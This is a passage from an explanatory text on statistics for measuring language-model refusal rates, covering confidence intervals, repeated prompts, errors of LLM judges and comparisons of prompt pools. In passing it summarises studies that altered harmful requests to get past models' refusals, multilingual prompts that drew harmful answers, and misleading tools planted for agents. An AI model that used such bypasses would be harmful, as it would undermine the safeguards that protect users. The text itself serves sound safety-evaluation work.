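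Flips do not always cancel out. In an extension of the study to 15 models, Kadadekar counted 159 changes from compliance to refusal and 81 in the opposite direction. In another experiment, which varied the other requests in the batch, 28 of 31 flips were towards compliance. That experiment found no overall effect, but it could reliably detect only differences of 4.7 percentage points or more. Kadadekar recommends testing a model with the batch settings and software that its users will get. The refusal rate can change between two runs by no more than the share of labels that flip, so if 1 per cent flip, it changes by at most 1 percentage point.

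### The variance of a rate from repeated prompts

The earlier formula for the variance of a generalized refusal rate can be derived by splitting each label, scored as 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, into three parts:

label = average refusal chance + prompt effect + answer effect

The prompt effect is the difference between the prompt's refusal probability and the average for all such prompts. The answer effect is the remaining difference, which comes from randomness in that one answer.

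With n prompts asked R times each (R is the K of the earlier formula), the prompt effect averages out only over the n prompts, while the answer effect averages out over all n × R answers. Since the two effects are uncorrelated, their variances add:

variance of the refusal rate = between-prompt variance ÷ n + within-prompt variance ÷ (n × R)

Here the between-prompt variance is the variance of the refusal chances pᵢ, and the within-prompt variance is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Their sum is always p(1 − p), where p is the average refusal chance.

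In the invented pool with 16 borderline prompts, the within-prompt variance is 0.16 × 0.25 = 0.04. The total is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, which leaves 0.12 between prompts. If other prompts of this kind have the same mix of refusal chances, the standard errors for n = 100 are

R = 1: √(0.12 ÷ 100 + 0.04 ÷ 100) = 0.040, or 4.0 percentage points

R = 5: √(0.12 ÷ 100 + 0.04 ÷ 500) = 0.036, or 3.6 percentage points

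Repeating each prompt to collect five times as many answers reduces the standard error by only a tenth, and no number of repeats could bring it below 3.5 points. The 500 answers give a standard error of 3.6 points, about the same as 125 independent answers from prompts asked once each (0.16 ÷ 0.00128 = 125).

Repeats help more when a larger share of the variance is within questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works through a case in which the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 over the questions. The between-question variance is 1/12 and the within-question variance is 1/6. Asking each question twice reduces the total variance by a third, and unlimited repeats would reduce it by two thirds. In the invented pool, unlimited repeats would remove only a quarter, because the model either always refuses or never refuses 84 of the 100 prompts.

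With real data, the tester does not know the refusal chances but can estimate both components from the repeats. For a prompt with r refusals in R answers, the estimated within-prompt variance is

(r ÷ R) × (1 − r ÷ R) × R ÷ (R − 1)

If a model refuses a prompt in four of five answers, the sample variance for that prompt is 0.8 × 0.2 × 5/4 = 0.2. The average of these variances over all prompts estimates the within-prompt variance. The between-prompt variance is the variance of the prompts' observed refusal rates minus 1/R of the within-prompt variance, where R is the number of answers per prompt. The subtraction is needed because a rate from five answers also varies by chance. One answer per prompt is not enough to separate the two components.

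The tester doesn't need to separate them just to calculate the standard error. Miller recommends averaging the results for each question, then calculating the standard error of those averages. For refusals, this means dividing the standard deviation of the prompts' refusal rates by √n.

### Counting repeats as new prompts

Treating all 500 answers as independent would make the interval half as wide as it should be, because the square root of p(1 − p) ÷ n with n = 500 gives a standard error of 1.8 points instead of the correct 3.6.

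Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, shows how treating repeated attempts as independent can change a conclusion. The study tested AI systems that look for defects planted in computer code. Each system examined eight cases three times. One system found the defect in 22 of 24 attempts and another in 14 of 24. If all the attempts were independent, two equally good systems would differ by at least this much only 1.7 per cent of the time, which most researchers would call significant. But the attempts were not independent. In 21 of the 32 combinations of case and system, all three attempts had the same outcome. When Kwon treated the eight cases as the units, the probability rose to 6.25 per cent, above the usual limit of 5 per cent.

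Repeated answers are closer to independent evidence when the question is about a single prompt. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) gave models the same safety prompts many times and estimated how often each prompt led to a failure, treating every answer as a separate trial. Models with similar scores after a few answers per prompt sometimes had clearly different failure rates after many. Broadwater cautions that repeated answers may still be correlated, for instance because of temporary server conditions, which would make the calculated uncertainty too small. Spreading the repeats over several days would reduce this risk.

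Some testers set the temperature to 0 to remove the variation within prompts. Miller advises against this unless temperature 0 is the setting of interest. Suppose that refusal chances at temperature 1 are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that temperature 0 turns every chance above one half into certain refusal and every other chance into certain compliance. The within-prompt variance falls from 1/6 to zero, but the between-prompt variance rises from 1/12 to 1/4. With one answer per prompt, the total variance is 1/4 at either temperature, but at temperature 0 the tester can no longer reduce it by repeating prompts. The average refusal rate can also change. If the chances at temperature 1 were spread evenly between one third and 1, the rate would rise from 67 to 75 per cent at temperature 0.

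These examples assume that the outcome depends on a single word. In a long answer, the model can switch between complying and refusing partway through, so the effect of temperature is harder to predict. The same problem limits another of Miller's suggestions, to read the probability of each possible answer from the model instead of sampling answers. That works for a multiple-choice question, but a judge usually needs the whole text to decide whether an answer is a refusal.

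### Four intervals for one pool

Suppose the model refuses 80 of 100 prompts, each asked once. The simple interval introduced earlier, called the normal approximation, is 80 ± 1.96 × 4.0, or 72.2 to 87.8 per cent. One weakness is that it calculates the standard error from the measured rate. If the true rate is 71 per cent, the true standard error is 4.5 points, not 4.0.

The Wilson interval avoids this problem. It contains every possible true rate p for which the measured rate m is no more than 1.96 standard errors away, with the standard error calculated from p itself. Solving that condition for p gives

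centre = (m + z² ÷ 2n) ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

half-width = z ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n) × √( m(1 − m) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n² )

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With m = 0.8 and n = 100, the centre is 0.789 and the half-width 0.078, so the interval runs from 71.1 to 86.7 per cent. The lower end is easy to check. A true rate of 71.1 per cent has a standard error of 4.53 points, and 71.1 + 1.96 × 4.53 is almost exactly 80. The interval extends further below 80 than above it because rates nearer 50 per cent have larger standard errors.

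The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact probabilities instead of standard errors. Its lower end, 70.8 per cent, is the true rate at which 80 or more refusals would occur 2.5 per cent of the time. Its upper end, 87.3 per cent, is the true rate at which 80 or fewer would occur 2.5 per cent of the time. If the labels are independent, at least 95 per cent of intervals calculated this way contain the true rate, but they are usually wider than necessary.

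A bootstrap replaces the formula with a simulation. A program draws 100 prompts at random from the 100 in the pool, putting each one back before the next draw, so some prompts appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates the refusal rate of this sample and repeats the process, for example 10,000 times. The interval spans the middle 95 per cent of the simulated rates.

The methods nearly agree for 80 refusals in 100 but not when the model refuses almost everything:

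| Method | 80 of 100 | 99 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 72.2 to 87.8% | 97.0 to 101.0% | 100 to 100% |
| Wilson | 71.1 to 86.7% | 94.6 to 99.8% | 96.3 to 100% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 70.8 to 87.3% | 94.6 to 99.97% | 96.4 to 100% |
| Bootstrap | about 72 to 88% | about 97 to 100% | 100 to 100% |

### Rates near 0 and 100 per cent

When a model refuses all 100 prompts, the measured rate p is 1, so p(1 − p) is zero and the normal approximation gives an interval with no width. The bootstrap does too, because every prompt in the pool is labelled "refusal" and every simulated sample therefore has a rate of 1.

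A model that refuses 100 times in a row may not always refuse. If its true refusal rate were 97 per cent, the chance of 100 refusals in a row would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The tester can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the model's non-refusal rate on such prompts is at most about 3 per cent. After n refusals in a row, this limit is approximately 3 ÷ n. The upper limit of the two-sided 95 per cent Wilson interval is higher, at 3.7 per cent, because it allows a 2.5 per cent chance of error at that end rather than 5 per cent.

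Such results are common for models with strong safety training. One Tülu 3 checkpoint refused all 100 disguised harmful prompts, and Zhang and colleagues reported a Wilson interval of 96 to 100 per cent for that rate. They chose the Wilson method because several of their rates were close to 0 or 100 per cent. Mistral-7B, for example, refused one of 100 benign prompts, and the normal approximation would have given a lower limit below zero.

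A result of zero harmful answers needs an interval too. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, tested eight open models on 200 English prompts from HarmBench, and three of them gave no harmful answers. The Wilson interval for 0 out of 200 has an upper limit of 1.9 per cent, which applies only to prompts like the ones tested. When the researchers used versions of the prompts in other languages, one of the three models, Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, gave harmful answers to 13.7 per cent of them on average.

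The normal approximation can be unreliable even when the result is not extreme. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, checked how often different intervals contain the true value. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, the basis of the normal approximation.) They drew 100 true success rates evenly between 0 and 1, and for each rate they simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes, from 3 to 100 questions. At 100 questions, the 95% intervals from the normal approximation contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They contained it less often in smaller tests, and bootstrap intervals also fell short of 95%. Wilson intervals came close to 95% at all sizes.

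That 92.5 per cent is an average over all possible rates, but refusal rates in safety tests are often near 0 or 100 per cent, where the approximation is least accurate. Suppose the true refusal rate is 98 per cent. A pool of 100 prompts will then produce 100 refusals about 13 per cent of the time, giving an interval of "100 to 100", which misses the true rate. So at most about 87 per cent of the intervals can contain the true rate.

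### Where Miller and Bowyer disagree

Miller recommends the normal approximation as the default, and Bowyer and colleagues wrote their paper partly in response. Their disagreement is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Miller justifies the approximation for tests with many questions and suggests that new tests have at least 1,000. Bowyer and colleagues accept that it works well with thousands, but they point out that many newer tests have only tens or hundreds because expert-written questions are expensive, and that a large test often consists of small parts with separate results.

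They decline to name a number of questions above which the approximation is safe, because it depends on the circumstances. They argue that nobody needs one, since the better methods are as easy to use and perform no worse on large tests. This is convincing for a single refusal rate. The Wilson interval takes one line of code, and for 80 refusals in 100 each endpoint differs from the normal approximation's by about a percentage point, so a tester can always use it without any disadvantage.

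The two papers also give different reasons for avoiding the bootstrap. Miller considers it unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the statistic is complicated, while Bowyer and colleagues object that its intervals are too narrow in small samples.

A larger difference concerns questions that come in groups, such as several about one text. Miller adjusts the standard error for the correlation within groups, which made it up to three times as large in data from real models. Bowyer and colleagues found in simulations that even the adjusted intervals were too narrow for small tests. They prefer Bayesian methods, which start from a range of plausible values and update it with the data. For a single rate, if every value from 0 to 100 per cent starts out equally plausible, 80 refusals in 100 give a Bayesian interval of 71 to 87 per cent, the same as the Wilson interval to the nearest percentage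 point.

For grouped questions, only a Bayesian model that accounted for the groups gave intervals that contained the true value as often as intended at every test size. The comparison favoured this model because the data were simulated from the same distributions it assumed. When Bowyer and colleagues changed the distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the normal approximation and often did better. This supports using Bayesian intervals for small tests, but they may not contain the true value exactly 95 per cent of the time if the prompts differ in ways the model leaves out.

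### Intervals for prompts with several answers

The Wilson and Clopper-Pearson formulas apply to independent labels, so a tester with five answers per prompt cannot use n = 500. With 400 refusals in 500 answers, that would give a Wilson interval of 76 to 83 per cent. If the variance components are 0.12 and 0.04, as in the invented pool, the 500 answers estimate the refusal rate only as precisely as 125 independent answers would, and using n = 125 gives 72 to 86 per cent. The second interval is approximate because the 125 is calculated from estimated variance components.

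The bootstrap is useful here if it draws whole prompts, each with all five of its answers, because the simulated samples then vary as new sets of prompts would. In the invented pool, the standard deviation of the simulated rates would be about 3.6 points. Drawing single answers from the 500 would repeat the mistake of counting them as independent and give 1.8 points. If a pool contains paraphrases, the bootstrap should draw whole groups of paraphrases, with all their answers, for the same reason.

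None of this works when all 500 answers are refusals. The estimated variance is then zero both between and within prompts, so the data cannot show how many independent answers the 500 are equivalent to. The Wilson formula with n = 500 gives a lower limit of 99.2 per cent, but that is justified only if repeats are as informative as new prompts. The cautious choice is to count each prompt once, as if the tester had not repeated it, which gives n = 100 and a lower limit of 96.3 per cent.

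## Checking the judge that labels refusals

All the intervals so far assume that the judge labels every answer correctly. If it mistakes some answers for refusals, adding prompts narrows the interval but does not remove the bias. Before trusting a difference between pools, a tester needs to know how often the judge errs in each direction and whether those error rates differ between pools.

### Phrase lists, classifiers and language models

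*Measuring What Matters* (2025), a framework for testing the safety of AI applications, describes three kinds of judge. The simplest is phrase matching, which labels an answer as a refusal if it contains an expression such as "I cannot". It costs almost nothing to run and always gives the same text the same label. However, it misses refusals phrased in unexpected ways, and it can mislabel a requested letter as a refusal because the letter contains an apology.

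A trained classifier is a model that has learned from labelled examples, so it can recognise a refusal that uses none of the listed phrases. It may need further training if a chatbot refuses in an unusual style. A general language model can also act as judge if the tester gives it a rubric, which is written instructions for labelling. It takes more account of context, and the tester can add a rule when a new kind of answer turns up, but its labels can change with the wording of the rubric or from one run to the next.

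Comparisons with human labels show that phrase matching can miss most refusals. On the 50 hand-labelled answers in *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026), phrase matching found 36 per cent of the refusals and mislabelled none of the other answers. A classifier found 84 per cent of the refusals and correctly labelled 88 per cent of the other answers. The reported accuracies imply that about 25 of the answers were refusals, so the Wilson interval for the classifier's 84 per cent runs from about 65 to 94 per cent. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) used 200 answers from 32 models, and phrase matching found 56.4 per cent of the refusals. If a model refused 80 of 100 prompts, a judge with that detection rate would find about 45 of the 80 refusals.

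The gap is not always so large. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports 90.0 per cent agreement with human labels for phrase matching and 96.3 per cent for a classifier. Phrase lists work well when models refuse in stock phrases, but a model's wording can change during training. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) measured over-refusal in versions of Google's Gemma model with a phrase list and with LlamaGuard-3, a classifier built to detect harmful content. For the base model, which had not yet learned to follow instructions, the phrase list gave an over-refusal rate of 0.4 per cent and the classifier 3.2 per cent. For the fine-tuned versions, the phrase list usually gave the higher rate. Part of any rise that phrase matching records during training may therefore come from the model learning to say "I cannot".

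### Answers that are hard to label

A model may state a refusal and then supply the requested text, or promise help and deliver nothing. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) labels answers by what they deliver, regardless of any stated refusal or promise. An answer that delivers the whole task is full compliance, one that delivers a recognisable part is partial compliance, and anything else is non-compliance. Two of the researchers refined the rules over three practice rounds, then independently labelled 100 answers and agreed on every one. GPT-5.5, given the same rules and 25 examples, matched the human labels on 95 of the 100.

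Other researchers define the labels differently. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts an evasive reply with no substance as a refusal. It also counts an on-topic answer as a refusal if the model has left out the details that would make it usable. Under Larsen's three labels, the same answer could count as partial. The paper labels a reply ambiguous when the model responds to a vague but harmless prompt by asking what the user means.

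Larsen's data show how much the treatment of partial answers can matter. Two judges, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, applied the same rubric to the same 35,005 answers. They agreed on 89.1 per cent of the labels, but the counts that Larsen published give four different refusal rates:

| Judge | Partial answers counted as compliance | Partial answers counted as refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 87.0% | 94.4% |
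| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 80.4% | 91.7% |

The lowest and highest figures differ by 14 points, although the answers are identical. The gap between the lowest and highest of the invented pools A to D is the same size. Counting partial answers as refusals brings the two judges closer together, because many of their disagreements were about whether an answer was a refusal or a partial answer. Reporting partial answers separately lets readers calculate the rate either way.

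Phrase matching counts incoherent text as compliance because the text contains no refusal phrase. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent Llama 2 each of 50 plain harmful requests 100 times and counted a request as successful if at least one answer passed the judge. All 50 requests succeeded under phrase matching, compared with 50 per cent when a language model judged the answers with a rubric and about 42 per cent in the researchers' own informal reading. Some of the answers without a refusal phrase were jumbled text containing words from the request.

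In the main part of the study, the researchers altered the requests to get past three models' refusals. The average success rate was 68.3 per cent under phrase matching, 20.0 per cent under a classifier and 26.8 per cent under the rubric judge. Much of this gap comes from the judges measuring different things. Phrase matching counts any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, while the rubric judge assesses whether the answer is specific and convincing. The judges also used different methods to choose among several answers to one request. One model merely restated the request in 31 of its 50 final answers. A tester can label such answers separately instead of counting them as refusals or as harmful help.

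A length limit can cut an answer off before the model has either refused or complied. Larsen's limit was 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), which a model that begins with a long preamble could easily reach. The tester can raise the limit and rerun those prompts, or report the unfinished answers separately. Labelling all unfinished answers the same way can distort the results. Messing (2026) used five prompt wordings in a test described in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. One wording did not ask for a single-letter answer, and many answers were cut off. Messing left that wording out. Scoring the unfinished answers as wrong would have raised the share of variance related to prompt wording to 70 per cent.

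### How the judge's instructions and settings change the result

*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) tested one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with twelve differently worded prompts that shared the same definition of harm. With each prompt, the judge labelled six models' answers to 400 HarmBench requests. The measured rate of harmful answers from DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3 to 37.5 per cent, a 24.2-point spread caused only by the judge's prompt. Some of the prompts differed in method, for example by asking the judge to assess an answer claim by claim, but three that differed only in phrasing still gave results up to 20.1 points apart.

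These are the extremes of several results, so two wordings picked at random would usually differ by less. The effect depends on the model and the kind of request. GPT-4.1's rate moved by only 2.1 points. The rate on copyright requests, which made up a quarter of the set, moved by 39.6 points. No other category moved by more than 5.4. A new judge prompt could therefore shift the rate on a pool with many copyright requests and leave the rate on another pool almost unchanged. Zhang had no human labels, so the study cannot show which wording is most accurate.

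Messing compared the judge's wording with other sources of variation. Three judges labelled 141 answers to AILuminate prompts as safe or unsafe, using five wordings and three temperatures, eight times in each combination. Because every judge labelled every answer under every setting, Messing could estimate how much of the variance each source contributed. The largest shares in the current version of the paper are:

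| Source | Share of variance | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 43.8% | Some judges are stricter overall |
| Answer | 20.8% | Some answers are labelled unsafe more often by all judges |
| Answer and judge together | 16.7% | Judges disagree about particular answers |
| Wording and judge together | 12.4% | A wording affects some judges more than others |

The April 2026 version gave the largest share, 43.9 per cent, to disagreement about particular answers, so anyone who quotes these figures should say which version they come from. Labelling more answers averages out disagreements about particular ones, but it does not make a strict judge less strict. Messing shows this with data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. With 2,000 comparisons, 95% intervals based on one judge and one wording contained the average over all the judges and wordings only 78 per cent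 of the time, because the extra data had narrowed each interval around one judge's own result.

A judge can also give identical text different labels. For some prompts, all five of Larsen's repeats at temperature 0 produced exactly the same answer, so any difference between their labels came from the judge. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave mixed labels for 1 of 643 such prompts with Llama and 9 of 154 with Qwen 2.5. Larsen had not set a temperature for this judge, so it ran at the default of 1.0, which probably contributed.

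Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, found the same omission in safety-testing software from Japan's AI Safety Institute. Some borderline items passed in one run and failed in another, with disagreement of up to about 50 per cent over 20 runs. Setting the judge's temperature to 0 reduced the flips, but one or two of seven borderline items still changed, so the setting does not guarantee consistent labels. Some newer models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, no longer offer it. Because the items were borderline, the result does not show how often ordinary labels flip. A tester can measure the judge's noise by saving the answers and having the judge label a sample of them several times.

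### Correcting a rate for known errors

Two numbers describe how accurately a judge labels refusals. Sensitivity is the share of real refusals that it labels as refusals, and specificity is the share of other answers that it labels as something else. Random flips and consistent mistakes both lower these figures. The observed refusal rate combines the refusals that the judge catches with the other answers that it mislabels:

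observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving this for the true rate gives a correction named after Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains that the correction fails when its denominator is zero. The judge is then equally likely to label an answer a refusal whether or not it is one, so its labels contain no information about the true refusal rate.

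Take two new invented pools in which the judge reports a refusal rate of 80 per cent. It has a sensitivity of 0.95 in both. In the first pool, the requests are blunt, the model either refuses or complies plainly, and specificity is 0.90. In the other, the requests come with long stories, the model gives many hedged answers that the judge mistakes for refusals, and specificity is 0.70. The corrected rates are

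blunt requests: (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.70 ÷ 0.85 = 82.4 per cent

requests with stories: (0.80 + 0.70 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.50 ÷ 0.65 = 76.9 per cent

The judge's errors have hidden a difference of more than 5 points, and they can also create a difference where none exists. If the model actually refused 80 per cent of both pools, the same judge's labels would give refusal rates of 78 per cent for the blunt requests and 82 per cent for those with stories.

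The judge's errors distort the comparison less when they are equally common in both pools. The observed difference is then the true difference multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), so the errors shrink the gap but cannot create or reverse one. Pools B and C have observed rates of 74 and 88 per cent, a gap of 14 points. If the judge had a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90 in both pools, the true gap would be 16.5 points.

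The tester therefore has to know whether the judge's error rates are the same for every set of answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that error rates measured on one set of answers can correct results on another, provided that the judge's label depends only on whether the answer is truly right or wrong. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tests what happens when that condition fails. On one set of biology questions, the same judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. In this case study, using one set of error rates for both models gave the wrong ranking with high confidence.

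Refusals are unlikely to meet the condition, because hedged answers are harder to label than plain ones and pools differ in how many hedged answers they produce. It is safest to have people label a sample from each pool. A tester who compares several models or training checkpoints also needs a separate sample for each one, at least until the error rates prove stable.

### Putting the human labels into the interval

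Sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates from a limited number of human labels. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that several standard intervals treat both as known exactly, which makes the intervals too narrow. Lee, Zeng and colleagues include the uncertainty with this formula:

variance of the corrected rate = [ p(1 − p) ÷ n + (1 − t)² × c(1 − c) ÷ m₀ + t² × s(1 − s) ÷ m₁ ] ÷ (s + c − 1)²

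Here p is the observed rate from n independent answers, t is the corrected rate, s is sensitivity and c is specificity. In a separate sample, people labelled m₁ answers as refusals and m₀ as non-refusals.

Suppose each of the two new pools has 1,000 prompts, asked once each, and for each pool people label another 100 answers to prompts of the same kind, 60 of which are refusals. For the blunt requests, the standard error of the corrected rate is 3.3 points, and the 95% interval runs from 76% to 89%. Treating the judge's error rates as exact would give a standard error of only 1.5 points. For the requests with stories, the standard error of the corrected rate is 4.6 points, because the judge is less accurate on them. The corrected rates differ by 5.4 points, but the standard error of that difference is 5.7 points, so 100 human labels per pool are too few to show that the difference is real.

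Most of the uncertainty for the blunt requests comes from the estimate of sensitivity, so further labels are most useful on real refusals. Lee, Zeng and colleagues give a method for deciding, after a small pilot, how many real refusals and non-refusals to label. They also adjust the formula for small samples, much as the Wilson interval adjusts the normal approximation. Fiedler instead uses a bootstrap that resamples the test answers and the human-labelled answers separately each time.

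Another method starts from the human labels and uses the judge to adjust the estimate. Suppose people find 81 refusals in a random sample of 100 answers, while the judge finds 78 in the same sample and 80 per cent in the whole pool. The simplest version adds the difference between the judge's two rates to the human rate, giving 81 + (80 − 78) = 83 per cent. A refined version, which gives this adjustment less weight when the judge is poor, stayed more reliable than the Rogan-Gladen correction in Fiedler's simulations. Lee, Zeng and colleagues object that such methods become biased if the labelled sample is unlike the test answers. Labelling a random sample from each pool removes most of that concern.

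The people labelling the answers should not see the judge's labels, which could influence theirs. The sample should also be random, because checking only the answers that the judge labelled as refusals cannot reveal any refusals it missed. If there are only 100 answers, people can label all of them, and no correction for the judge is needed.

### Why several judges can share a mistake

Averaging several judges reduces the effect of any one judge's strictness, but judges often make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families a task that 100 people had also done for each item, deciding how one sentence relates to another. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39. The number of independent judges that would give an equally precise average is

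effective number = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation. For k = 9 and r = 0.39, the result is about 2.2, and with the same correlation no number of extra judges could raise it above 2.6. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, whereas independent judges would have been right almost always.

More accurate judges are not necessarily more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three together provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. The correlations may differ for refusals, which neither study tested.

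Averaging several judges does not reduce a bias they all share. Suppose the true refusal rate is 70 per cent and three judges all mistake hedged answers for refusals, reporting 78, 80 and 82 per cent. Their average is 80, which is 10 points too high, and their close agreement makes it look trustworthy. Checking a judge against a stronger model can also miss shared errors. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) found that their smallest judge gave mild or passing grades to 44 per cent of the cases that GPT-5 rated as serious. That is a good reason to reject the small judge, but the comparison would have counted any mistake the two models shared as agreement.

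Averaging is still useful when a tester has no human labels to identify the best judge. In one of Messing's tests, single combinations of judge, wording and temperature agreed with the majority of nine human raters between 66 and 84 per cent of the time, with a mean of 76.3 per cent. Averaging over judges and temperatures gave 80 per cent agreement, which was higher than most single combinations but lower than the best one. Messing could identify that combination only by comparing it with the human ratings.

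## Comparing independent prompt pools

The tester's model refused 82, 74, 88 and 76 per cent of the prompts in pools A to D. If the judge labelled every answer correctly, some of the spread between these rates comes from chance in which 100 prompts ended up in each pool. The rest comes from lasting differences between the pools, such as one team's habit of putting requests inside stories. The tester needs to know how much each contributes, because more prompts from the same sources would reduce the effect of chance but not the differences between sources.

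### Estimating the pool component

The mean refusal rate is 80 per cent, and the pools lie 2, −6, 8 and −4 points from it. The variance between them is

(2² + 6² + 8² + 4²) ÷ (4 − 1) = 120 ÷ 3 = 40 squared points

If all four pools were random draws from one large bank of prompts, luck would be the only source of variation. Each rate would then have a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100 = 0.0016, or 16 squared points. The part that luck does not account for is

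pool component = 40 − 16 = 24 squared points

The square root of 24 is 4.9, so the pools' refusal rates would typically still lie about 5 points from the overall mean even if each team wrote thousands of prompts and luck hardly mattered.

The subtraction sometimes gives a negative number because the observed variance also depends on chance. The tester should then report an estimate of zero, but this estimate does not prove that the pools are alike.

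The 24 squared points of variance reflect every difference between the pools, so the tester should check for simple causes before attributing them to the writers' style. Different mixes of harm categories could produce these four rates by themselves. Paraphrasing could also contribute. If each pool held only 20 distinct requests in five wordings each, chance alone could give a variance of 80, twice what the tester observed.

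### Could luck explain the whole spread?

A homogeneity test shows how often luck alone would produce a spread at least this large. For pools of equal size, the test statistic is the sum of the squared distances from the mean, divided by the variance expected from luck:

120 ÷ 16 = 7.5

If the four pools differed only by chance, this statistic would average 3, its degrees of freedom (the number of pools minus one). It would reach 7.5 or more about 6 per cent of the time (p = 0.058). This is just above the usual 5 per cent threshold, so the four pools give only weak evidence that the extra variation is real.

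The results do not rule out variation between the pools' true rates either. If those rates had a standard deviation of 4.9 points, a test with four pools of 100 prompts would give a p-value below 0.05 only about 37% of the time. The estimate of 4.9 is also very rough. If pool rates follow a normal distribution, its 95% interval runs from 0 to about 23 points.

### Three intervals for three claims

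The tester can calculate three intervals from the same four rates, each for a different claim:

| Question | Calculation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| What share of many more prompts would the model refuse if they came from these same four sources in equal numbers? | 80 ± 1.96 × √(16 ÷ 4) | 76 to 84% |
| What would the average rate be over many pools from teams like these? | 80 ± 3.18 × √(40 ÷ 4) | 70 to 90% |
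| What rate will the next pool of 100 prompts give? | 80 ± 3.18 × √(40 + 40 ÷ 4) | 58 to 100% |

The narrowest interval, 80 ± 3.9, treats all 400 prompts as one sample. It would be right if the four pools were random draws from one bank. It does not account for the chance that a fifth team would write prompts that the model refuses more or less often.

The interval of 80 ± 10 treats each pool as one observation, so the tester has four observations instead of 400. It uses the observed variance of 40, which already includes both the luck and the pool component, so the tester doesn't need to separate them. The multiplier comes from the t distribution and is 3.18 instead of 1.96 because four pools give only a rough estimate of the variance. It falls as the number of pools grows, to 2.26 with ten pools.

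The refusal rate of a single new pool is harder to predict than the average of many, because it also depends on which prompts the pool happens to contain and how they are written. This adds another 40 squared percentage points to the variance of the estimated mean. The calculated upper limit is 102.5 per cent, which is impossible, so the table shows 100. The same calculation with log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of refusals to other answers, keeps the interval below 100 and gives about 48 to 95 per cent. With only four pools, the limits for a new one are approximate.

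The tester can therefore claim that the model refuses 80 per cent of harmful requests of the kind that such teams write, with a margin of about 10 points. A test on one new pool could plausibly give a refusal rate of 65 per cent.

### When to merge pools

If a program drew the pools at random from one bank, the tester should merge them, because the labels A to D then carry no information and the merged pool is a larger sample from the same bank.

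*Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* shows how this works with seeds. The study tested AI systems that choose software tools for a user, after the researchers had added misleading tools to the list. A trial counted as a success if the system met the study's safety rule in all ten rounds. For each kind of misleading tool, five master seeds produced five separate samples of 200 trials. The table compares the spread of the five success rates with the spread that luck alone predicts:

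| Misleading tools | Success rates | Observed standard deviation | Expected from luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useless tools that look authoritative | 13 to 21% | 3.1 points | 2.7 points |
| Near-copies of good tools | 16 to 20% | 1.6 points | 2.7 points |
| Tools that demand extra access rights | 59 to 65% | 2.3 points | 3.4 points |
| Tools whose descriptions provoke refusals | 69 to 71% | 0.9 points | 3.2 points |
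| Tools for a related but different task | 71 to 74% | 1.1 points | 3.2 points |

Only the samples for the authoritative-looking tools varied more than chance predicts, but a homogeneity test on those five samples gives a p-value of about 0.27. The researchers merged each set of five samples into 1,000 trials, which both the design and the data justify. For the authoritative-looking tools, the upper confidence limit on the success rate is about 23 per cent for a typical sample of 200 and 20 per cent for the merged trials.

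The merged limit still applies only to the source of the test items. For tools that demand extra access rights, the upper limit was 65 per cent on the main collection of tools but 50 per cent on another collection. All five original samples had given rates of at least 59 per cent. Running more seeds on the main collection would have narrowed the interval around 63 per cent without revealing the much lower rate on the other collection.

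*RAS* provides a similar contrast for prompts. It measured how closely the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B matched a pattern associated with refusal. For each set size, it drew 1,000 random sets from a bank of 200 harmful prompts. The standard deviation of the average score was 0.0621 with one prompt per set and 0.0177 with 11, about 3.5 times smaller. The square-root rule predicts a factor of 3.3, and drawing without replacement from a small bank makes the reduction slightly larger. If every set had contained all 200 prompts, the standard deviation would have been zero.

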